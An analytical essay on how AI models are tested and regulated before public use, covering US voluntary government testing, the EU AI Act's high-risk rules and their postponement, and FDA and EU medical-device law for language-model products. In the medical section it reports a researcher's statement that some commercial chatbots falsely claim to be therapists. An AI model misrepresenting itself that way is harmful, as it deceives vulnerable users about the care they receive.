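One advantage of the voluntary approach is speed. CAISI could sign new agreements and renegotiate old ones while Congress failed to agree on a law, and NIST says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with AI. The government also has expertise that no private auditor can match, especially in the NSA, and uses it in classified tests. Cooperation may also produce better access. A model without its safeguards is sensitive, and a company might be more reluctant to hand one over if the same officials could fine it for what they found. The EU's experience gives this some support, since its AI Office has legal powers but has still had to keep asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

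That comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU, though, because the AI Office was investigating incidents that had already happened, when any company would be careful about what it discloses. CAISI has not yet had to maintain a developer's cooperation through a serious disagreement. A developer that willingly shares its models when the results are reassuring may behave differently when the results are bad and a competitor is about to release. The government would most need the power to delay a release in that situation.

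Critics object mainly to the framework's secrecy. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish it. They accept that national security may justify withholding parts of the framework, but want to know its standards, structure and requirements. They argue that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also worry that the government could use its early access to models to deny or restrict public access. The order gives the government no legal power to do this, but a company that depends on federal goodwill might treat a private request to delay a release as an instruction, and nobody outside would know if the process were confidential.

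The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The federation considers the added time and cost manageable.

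That seems a sensible fix, because it would keep the test questions secret while letting someone besides the NSA check the judgement. But it would not give anyone the power to act on a bad result. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risk.

### Whether a purchasing agency can see the results

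Under these arrangements, buying a model does not entitle an agency to the government's test results. The CAISI agreements are meant to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do, and agencies with national security experts can take part through the taskforce. An American counterpart of the benefits agency that uses Alder would probably have no one on the taskforce. It could ask CAISI for its findings, but NIST's announcement describes no procedure for such requests and no duty to answer them.

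Under the executive order, officials share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not list purchasing agencies as recipients, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Separate federal purchasing memoranda govern what civilian buyers must do themselves, and the national security memorandum NSPM-11 does the same for military and intelligence buyers.

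An agency otherwise has only public information, such as the reports that California's law requires and whatever the embedded evaluators publish. It could learn from these that a model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which is worth knowing before connecting the model to a claims database. The agency has to negotiate for anything more, and could make disclosure of the developer's own test results a condition of the contract. If it buys through an integrator, however, the integrator may not have those results.

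The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to make it easier for federal agencies, local authorities and rural hospitals to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital could therefore receive a model that the NSA has classed as having advanced cyber capabilities, but the order does not provide for telling the hospital what the tests found.

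## When a public body uses a model for a high-risk purpose in the EU

The EU's AI Act also creates duties that depend on what people use a system for. A company that builds a benefits tool on a small model will have to test the tool before selling it, even if the model's developer has no duties under Article 55. The agency that buys the tool will have to assess its effects on people's rights before first using it. These duties, in Chapter III of the Act, do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

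### Which public uses are high-risk

Chapter III covers high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as one in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under existing EU product law, as some medical devices do. It can also qualify through its intended purpose, if that purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

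Much of the list covers government work. Under essential services, it includes systems that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, according to the text reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The other areas appear in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Police tools are high-risk if they assess whether someone will offend, profile people during an investigation or judge the reliability of evidence. Migration tools are high-risk if they assess the risk posed by people seeking to enter, or help officials examine asylum and visa applications. The list also covers tools for admissions, marking and cheating detection in education, and tools that assist judges. A private contractor's system counts too if the contractor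 does this work on an authority's behalf.

*Essential Services*, a page from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives examples of which benefits systems are high-risk. A system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, so the claims software built on Alder is too. A chatbot is high-risk if it answers the case handler's legal questions about a particular application, but exempt if it only supplies facts, such as the applicant's age. Software that only directs an application to the right official is not on the list of high-risk uses.

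The exemptions come from Article 6(3), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their health or finances by automated means, is never exempt. The provider decides whether its own system is exempt, and must document its reasoning before sale and enter the system in an EU database.

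Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't get an exemption simply by having a person approve each output. Splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts wouldn't exempt it either, because the European Commission would treat the combination as one system. However, the help desk exempts software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, reasoning that the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. That seems optimistic, since people use summaries to avoid reading the reports, and a summary that omits a diagnosis could cause someone to lose a benefit.

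The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

### Who carries out the conformity assessment

The provider of a high-risk system must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service. These requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For the claims software, the provider is the integrator, which sells the product under its own name.

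Article 9 is more specific about testing than Article 55. The provider must test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Suppose the integrator decides that its software may wrongly recommend refusal for at most 5% of valid claims. It runs the software on 100 old claims that officers rightly granted, and the software gets three wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the true rate could still be above the limit. With 30 errors in 1,000 claims, the interval narrows to between 2% and 4.3%, and the integrator can be fairly confident that the software meets its limit. Article 9 leaves both the limit and the sample size to the provider.

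For most systems listed in Annex III, the provider also judges the result. Under Article 43, it checks its own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Within Annex III, only biometric systems may need a notified body, and their providers can do the assessment themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Providers of AI in regulated products follow the procedure in the relevant product law.

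A system that matches faces may therefore need an outside assessment, while one that helps to decide an asylum claim does not. Recital 125 of the Act describes this limit as suitable for an initial phase because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, where the risks are different. That description of the certifiers is fair, but the limit leaves the integrator as the only body that must test the claims software before the agency receives it.

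### How a public body becomes the provider

A public body that buys a finished product is normally a deployer. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the amended text of the rule that can turn it into a provider, with the duty to carry out the conformity assessment. This happens in any of three situations:

- The body puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. If the benefits agency relabels the integrator's software as its own, it becomes the provider, although a contract can leave the obligations with the integrator.
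- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Replacing Alder with a cheaper model could qualify.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that the system becomes high-risk.

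The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. It has to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out these forms of help and made failing to provide them punishable by a fine. It also kept an exception for an original provider that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

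### A chatbot that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a second benefits agency can't afford claims software and subscribes to Alder's chat assistant. A manager writes standing instructions for the assistant to read each new claim, score the claimant's need from 1 to 100 and rank the claims. Officers work down the list from the top, and in a busy month they don't reach the bottom.

This use is almost certainly high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that assesses applications for income support and prioritises them when resources are limited, since the order affects whether and when people receive the money. Scoring need from someone's income, health and family circumstances also looks like profiling, which rules out the exemption the agency might claim on the grounds that ranking only prepares for an officer's decision.

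Identifying the provider is harder because it depends on how Alder's developer has described the assistant. If the developer advertised it for all kinds of office work without consistently excluding high-risk uses, then under the European Commission's draft, the intended purpose includes those uses and the assistant was high-risk from the start. The developer is then responsible for the conformity assessment, and the agency remains a deployer unless it rebrands or substantially modifies the assistant. A sentence in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses would not protect the developer if its sales material showed caseworkers using the assistant to sort claims.

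If the developer has excluded high-risk uses clearly and everywhere, the agency has changed the intended purpose and become the provider, even if it only meant to buy a subscription. It must then set thresholds and test the ranking, perhaps on old claims that experienced officers have already ranked. It should check whether the assistant ranks some groups too low, such as people who write poorly in the official language. It must also write technical documentation, run a quality management system, sign the declaration and register the system.

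The agency may have to do it without help, because the exclusion that made it the provider can also release the developer from the duty to cooperate. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data behind a high-risk system, including training data, and the agency has never seen Alder's training data. Its one remaining argument is that a separate paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the exception to the duty to cooperate does not mention that paragraph. But a developer that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign such an agreement. The agency would probably do better to buy a product offered for this purpose.

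The example assumes that a manager set up the ranking deliberately. If a few officers paste claims into the assistant and ask which look urgent, it is less clear that the agency has modified anything. The Act requires a high-risk system's provider to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" when it assesses risks, but Article 25 does not specify when staff habits amount to a new intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that article.

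### What a public deployer must do before first use

The agency that bought the integrator's claims software has lighter duties, which are set out in Articles 26, 27 and 49 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

The agency must organise its work so that staff use the software according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions require officers to read a claim before looking at the recommendation, the agency needs to give them time to do so. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A junior officer who needs a manager's signature to depart from the recommendation would hardly have that authority. If the agency controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the software's intended purpose.

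Before using the system, the agency must check that the provider has registered it in the EU database. If the system isn't registered, the agency may not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. The agency must also register its own use. Most of these entries will be public, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section.

Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most Annex III systems. Critical infrastructure is the main exception. The agency must describe:

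- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they may suffer
- how staff will oversee the system
- what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The agency then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The AI Office has to produce a questionnaire for this. The agency can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, and in similar cases it can also rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider.

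This is the Act's main deployment-time assessment, and an agency can complete it without running the software. It can write that claimants with irregular earnings risk being wrongly refused, and describe how officers will catch the mistakes, without finding out how often mistakes happen. The provider must give the agency information about the system's accuracy and known risks, but the figures may be based on claims handled by another agency. A careful agency would first try the software on its own old cases. Article 27 gives it a good reason to do so but does not explicitly require it.

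### Who supervises these systems

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, but the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. The AI Office therefore supervises Alder's chat assistant, while a national authority supervises the integrator's claims software. Exceptions to the AI Office's role include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police and border authorities provide.

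The arrangement suits the chat assistant because the AI Office already regulates the model inside it and can trace a fault between the two. But the office has exclusive power over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the chat assistant ranked claims badly while its developer was still the provider, the AI Office would investigate the developer and a national authority would investigate the agency. The national authority could ask the AI Office to act, but would have to wait up to four months for an answer. If the agency had become the provider, the national authority would presumably handle the case alone, because different bodies would then be responsible for the model and the system.

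### The postponement to 2027, 2028 and 2030

The Digital Omnibus, dated 8 July 2026 in the Official Journal (the EU's legal gazette), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 43 and 49, which come later in the chapter, have formally applied since August, but they have little effect until Article 6, which defines a high-risk system, applies.

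For systems on the market before the new dates, the rules will generally apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private user's unchanged system may never have to comply. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

The extra time applies to the type of system, so later copies get it too. If the integrator sells its claims software to one agency in November 2027, it can sell the same version to another in 2029, and neither sale requires a conformity assessment until August 2030. A provider that hurries to sell a single copy before the deadline can therefore delay the assessment by up to 32 months for every later customer. The rules on modification after deployment cover how long a product built on a frequently updated model can count as unchanged.

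The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and of national authorities ready to enforce the rules. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for standards by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and that the bodies missed both dates. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Without the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard brings, the integrator can't be sure that 1,000 claims are an adequate test, and authorities in different countries could disagree.

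IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based companies were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, and that the Commission's delay in issuing its guidelines helped speed the Digital Omnibus through.

Public bodies are adopting these systems now. If a badly tested system refuses someone a benefit in early 2027, a standard that arrives later that year won't help them. The lack of standards is a decent reason to give providers more time, because they could otherwise spend heavily on a conformity assessment and still fail it. It is a much weaker reason to postpone deployers' obligations, because an agency can put a competent official in charge of the software and write down whom it might harm without a European standard. The agency's assessment would have been less thorough without the provider's documentation, but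 the EU could have let at least parts of Articles 26 and 27 apply on time.

### Which duties bind today

Public bodies already have to obey the Act's prohibitions. Eight prohibitions, including bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. An agency that marked claimants down for unrelated behaviour, such as what they post online, could be breaking the ban on social scoring.

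The closest thing to a testing requirement now in force for public deployers applies to police who want to use live facial recognition to identify people in public. The Act allows this only for limited purposes and where national law permits it. Police must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system, and each use needs authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases, registration and authorisation can follow shortly afterwards. Article 5 sets these conditions, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it.

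*La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. These duties are meant to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, so they matter if claimants talk to a chatbot, but much less if only officials use it. Public bodies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the Digital Omnibus softened this duty so that they don't have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

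If the second agency started ranking claims with Alder's assistant tomorrow, data protection law would very probably require an impact assessment first, because the scores evaluate people's personal circumstances and affect their income. The AI Act would not yet require anyone to check whether the assistant put the right claims at the top.

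## Medical devices and the public hospitals that buy general-purpose tools

Medical device law already requires makers to show that a product is safe for a stated use before they sell it. The United States has had such a law since 1976 and the EU since the early 1990s, and both cover software. But nobody has had to evaluate Alder's chat assistant, because the hospital bought it as an office product and its doctors found a medical use for it. A public hospital might still expect someone to have evaluated any AI tool that its doctors consult about patients.

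### How a product becomes a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Regulators look for that intention in the label, the instructions, the sales material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. A recital to the regulation adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when a hospital uses it. American law also defines a device by its intended use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices there, can consider advertising.

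Suppose Alder's developer sells the assistant for office work, and its terms forbid customers to rely on it for diagnosis or treatment. The developer then does not have to evaluate it as a medical device, even if the assistant answers questions about drug interactions well. But if an integrator connects Alder to a database of medicines and sells the result to hospitals as an interaction checker, that product is a medical device in the EU. The Court of Justice decided in 2017, in a French case about prescribing software, that a program is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect interactions or excessive doses, even though it does not act on the patient's body.

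A doctor could get the same answer from both products, but only the integrator would have had to show that the answer is reliable. The rule makes sense for a word processor, whose maker can't test every use or influence what a doctor types. It suits Alder less well, because its developer trained it partly on medical text and can easily foresee that doctors will ask it medical questions.

A disclaimer may not keep an assistant outside device law if the developer advertises it with pictures of doctors checking prescriptions. A regulator could treat those pictures as evidence of a medical purpose, much as under the AI Act. But a developer that keeps its marketing general can stay outside device law, and MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots did not fall under the FDA's purview.

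Patients use general-purpose chatbots for medical purposes even when the makers state no such purpose. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2025, William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a survey in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had done so for mental health. He also said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Makers would then no longer control whether the law applies, and regulators would have to decide which of a chatbot's many uses the developer should test. Under device law, regulators have always avoided that decision by holding makers to the purpose they state.

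### Medical software that American law leaves out

In the United States, even software with a medical purpose may not need review. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative software and some software that supports clinical decisions. Decision support software is excluded if it advises health professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

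The FDA relaxed its reading of this exclusion in January 2026 guidance. It had expected such software to offer a doctor several options. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The integrator might therefore be able to sell its interaction checker to an American hospital without FDA review, provided the checker shows the doctor the evidence behind each warning. In the EU, the same product would need a certificate. The American rule relies on doctors to check the basis of a recommendation, and it is doubtful that they will in a busy clinic. Language models add another problem, because they can give plausible explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. Since the exclusion covers only advice to professionals, a version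 of the checker for patients would probably be a device.

The FDA has also widened the range of digital tools that count as wellness products and so aren't regulated as devices. Since 2024, for example, Dexcom has used generative AI to give wellness advice to people who wear its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The company said it had not needed a premarket submission for this, according to MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, described most generative AI tools now on sale as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Until the agency makes its requirements clearer, their makers are focusing on functions that fall outside device law, such as administrative work.

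In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, but the paper does not settle which functions count as devices. Covington considers this a critical omission for many developers (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

### The American routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers can sell most Class I devices without prior review. For the others there are three main routes:

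- **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the Act. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already lawfully on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
- **De Novo classification**, for a new kind of device that has no predicate but poses only low or moderate risk. The FDA decides what controls it needs, and later makers can use it as their predicate.
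- **Premarket approval**, for Class III. The maker must provide scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective.

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA has authorised about 1,600 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) route. That route relies on comparison with an older product, so makers can often complete it without a clinical trial. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital.

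Those numbers look worse than they are. A maker can learn whether software finds fractures by testing it on old X-rays with known results, without a mortality trial. But for nearly every device on the list, a hospital would be going beyond the evidence if it took FDA clearance to mean that the product improves patients' health.

### The European route

Rule 11 of the EU regulation assigns software to one of four classes, I, IIa, IIb or III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

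A missed interaction can kill, so on a literal reading the integrator's checker might belong in Class III. Official guidance lets manufacturers consider how far the software drives the decision, and the integrator would surely argue for a lower class. Even in Class IIa, however, the integrator cannot approve its own product. A notified body must examine its quality system and technical documentation and issue a certificate before the first sale. The checker therefore needs an outside assessment, which software for public benefits will not need even once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

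The integrator must also carry out a clinical evaluation. It collects and appraises clinical data from published studies, an equivalent device or its own investigations to show that the checker works as claimed and that the benefits outweigh the risks. This evaluation covers only the stated purpose. If the integrator offers the checker for adults, for example, the certificate is not evidence that it works for newborns.

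### Whether anyone has authorised a device that uses a language model

UpDoc, an American company, announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its software. The company described it as the first medical device with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods (2026). But in September a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI.

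The public record may explain the discrepancy, according to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) by the consultancy Innolitics. On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which manages insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes, through the 510(k) pathway. Innolitics could not tell whether the June announcement concerned that clearance or a later one.

Before a patient uses UpDoc's insulin-dosing software, a clinician sets the dosing instructions, glucose targets and safety rules. The patient reports blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A conversational program, which Innolitics believes uses a language model, turns these reports into structured data, and a separate program calculates the next dose by the clinician's fixed rules. In its 510(k) submission, UpDoc compared the product with a predicate device, an older insulin calculator called d-Nav.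 The 510(k) summary lists no clinical testing of the product, although Innolitics links its origins to a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice-based system for adjusting insulin.

The FDA may regard the dose calculator as the device and the conversation as a way of entering data. Officials have not explained, so this is a guess, but it would make both statements roughly true. On the available evidence, a cleared American device probably now includes a language model, but the model collects information and does not choose the treatment.

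Even when the calculator follows fixed rules, errors in the conversation can affect the dose it recommends. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the program records a blood sugar of 150 instead of 115, the calculator will apply the clinician's rules to the wrong number. Testing the calculator alone would not reveal this mistake.

The FDA's record of the clearance does not name the underlying model. In early 2024, press reports said that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and some from Google. A hospital buying the product couldn't learn from the public file which company's model, or which version of it, its patients would be talking to.

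In Europe, a notified body seems to have gone further and certified a product in which a language model's own output informs treatment. In 2025 the German maker of Prof. Valmed, which uses a language model to answer doctors' clinical questions, announced that it had obtained a Class IIb certificate.

### Answering for a model that someone else trained

A company that builds a device on Alder is responsible for the whole device, including the part it didn't make. The FDA's discussion paper states that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and that evaluating the model alone is not enough. Device makers have long faced a milder version of this problem. An international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, has a category for "software of unknown provenance", such as an operating system. The manufacturer specifies what it needs from the component, reviews its known faults and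 plans for what happens if it fails.

That works for an operating system because its functions are documented and its faults tend to recur in the same conditions. But Alder may answer one question correctly and a rephrased version of it wrongly. The integrator also can't inspect the training data, so it can't easily tell whether its test questions were included. If they were, a high score might reflect only memorized answers.

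The FDA proposes to help with voluntary "foundation model device master files". Alder's developer could submit confidential information about the model to the agency, and device makers could refer to the file, with the developer's permission, when they apply to sell a device. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this with drug capsules, whose manufacturer may not want to reveal the capsules' ingredients to the company that fills them. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its device is safe, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes.

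The proposal would usefully let the FDA check what the integrator can't see. But the integrator could be legally responsible for a product the regulator knows more about than it does. Alder's developer, which has disclaimed medical use, can also decline to file. Its main reason to file would be the prospect of selling more access to device makers.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two stages in which a manufacturer might test a device. In benchmarking, the manufacturer runs the device on standard sets of questions or cases to measure its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. In clinical confirmation, the manufacturer looks for problems that arise with real patients and staff. One method is shadow deployment, in which the device runs alongside ordinary care but nobody acts on its output. Other methods use past patients' records, actors playing patients, or a prospective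 study.

The FDA proposes to base the amount of evidence on a device's risk, judged on two scales. One runs from software that only informs, through software that directs an action, to software that acts by itself. The other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. A checker that tells a doctor to stop a drug would rank fairly high on both, and the agency would not move it down the first scale for adding "talk to your doctor." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) agrees with that last point, but objects that the FDA's paper gives no firm criteria for placing a device on either scale. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design products around the categories instead of the risks.

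The FDA compares its approach to the way doctors qualify, through examinations and supervised practice. The Chamber objects to the term "competency" and wants manufacturers to show how a device performs at defined tasks. The Chamber seems right, because a doctor who passes a pharmacology examination will usually notice when a question makes no sense, while a language model with the same mark may not. Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how manufacturers should decide which results are acceptable, which arguably has to be settled before choosing a test.

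No test before sale can cover everything users might type. The FDA had already accepted this when its advisory committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, according to a summary by Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet. The FDA now asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Some arithmetic shows the attraction. Suppose the interaction checker gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 questions. The chance that a test with n questions reveals no such answer is

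0.999^n

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000, a manufacturer that tests it with 300 questions has a 74% chance of finding no dangerous answers. It takes about 3,000 questions to bring that chance below 5%. A hospital whose doctors ask 500 questions a day reaches 3,000 in six days, but it will also receive about three dangerous answers in that time. Monitoring can therefore find rare errors quickly, but only if somebody recognises them, and patients bear the risk in the meantime.

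The FDA has gone some way towards this bargain in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant outside such pilots to let later data make up for gaps in premarket evidence, even where its own guidance allows it.

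None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it neither proposes nor makes any change, and Covington thinks formal guidance could be months or years away. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some came from groups representing health care providers, which asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for these devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

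They are right about most of the evidence needed before sale. A small hospital can't repeat a manufacturer's benchmarks, and hundreds of hospitals shouldn't all have to. But the manufacturer doesn't know how the hospital's staff will use the device. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, divides the work differently in MedTech Dive's report. Vendors should make sure their products keep working, which in Owens's experience doesn't always happen, and hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly.

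### The dispute over which EU law should govern AI in devices

In the EU, the hospital's own duties are part of a dispute over whether the AI Act should cover medical devices at all. An AI medical device that a notified body must assess is a high-risk system under the Act, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI medical devices to fall into this category. Their manufacturers will have to comply with both the Act and medical device law once the Act's postponed rules take effect in August 2028.

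Manufacturers wanted their devices regulated through device law alone. MedTech Europe, their trade association, argues in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, and that a second set of obligations would add paperwork and delay patients' access to new products without improving safety. The European Parliament sided with manufacturers in the Digital Omnibus negotiations, but national governments in the Council did not, and the May 2026 deal kept devices under both device law and the AI Act.

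The deal did make concessions, such as letting the Commission limit particular requirements of the AI Act where device law already imposes equivalent ones. A device also no longer counts as high-risk because of a feature that only assists users or adds convenience, unless the feature's failure would endanger health or safety.

Three academics argue against industry's position in *Medical AI at Risk*, a paper on the website of Health Action International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines. They argue that device law covers a product's safety and performance but does not fully address biased training data or unequal results between groups of patients. Copying the AI Act's safeguards into device law would depend on later legislation with no guaranteed date or content. They also point out that device law is mainly about manufacturers. The AI Act would require hospitals to train staff,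 monitor the system and use it properly, but device law has no comparable duties.

Industry's complaint about duplication is fair, since documenting the same accuracy test in two formats helps nobody. But the Commission could use its new power to address that while leaving devices under the Act. The academics' point about hospitals is harder to answer. If only device law applied, the manufacturer of the interaction checker would still have to prove that it works, but a hospital that started using it without training anyone would break neither law.

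The argument has since moved to revising device law itself. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making that law the main framework for AI in devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. By June 2026 several governments supported this, although some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements for the sector, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). On 3 December, Parliament's public health committee approved a position that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

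TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks. The full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027 and must then reach agreement with the Council. Until a new law takes effect, the compromise of May 2026 stands.

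### England's two clinical safety standards

Hospitals in England already have a safety duty that applies whether or not a product is a medical device. The National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for health software, last reissued in 2018. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that put the software into use.

Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. The manufacturer records everything that could go wrong for a patient in a hazard log, rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, and adds controls where the risk is too high. It then gives its customers a report explaining why it considers the product safe. Under DCB0160, the hospital follows the same steps for its own wards and clinics, with its own safety officer, before using the product.

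An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The manufacturer may list omitted allergies as a hazard and name a doctor's reading of every draft as the control. The hospital's safety officer may know that one clinic always runs late and that its doctors are likely to sign drafts unread. The hospital could try the scribe there for a month and compare the notes with recordings, or have doctors enter allergies separately. DCB0160 requires a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, but sets no error rate and prescribes no particular test.

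NHS England published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. The guidance distinguishes products that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to summarise the consultation, which will probably be medical devices. It says hospitals should obtain the manufacturer's safety documents and complete their own assessment under DCB0160. Two months later, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer warned that scribes which did not meet the requirements were in wide use. Doctors could evidently start using a scribe before anyone in their organisation had assessed it, even though the duty to do so was clear enough.

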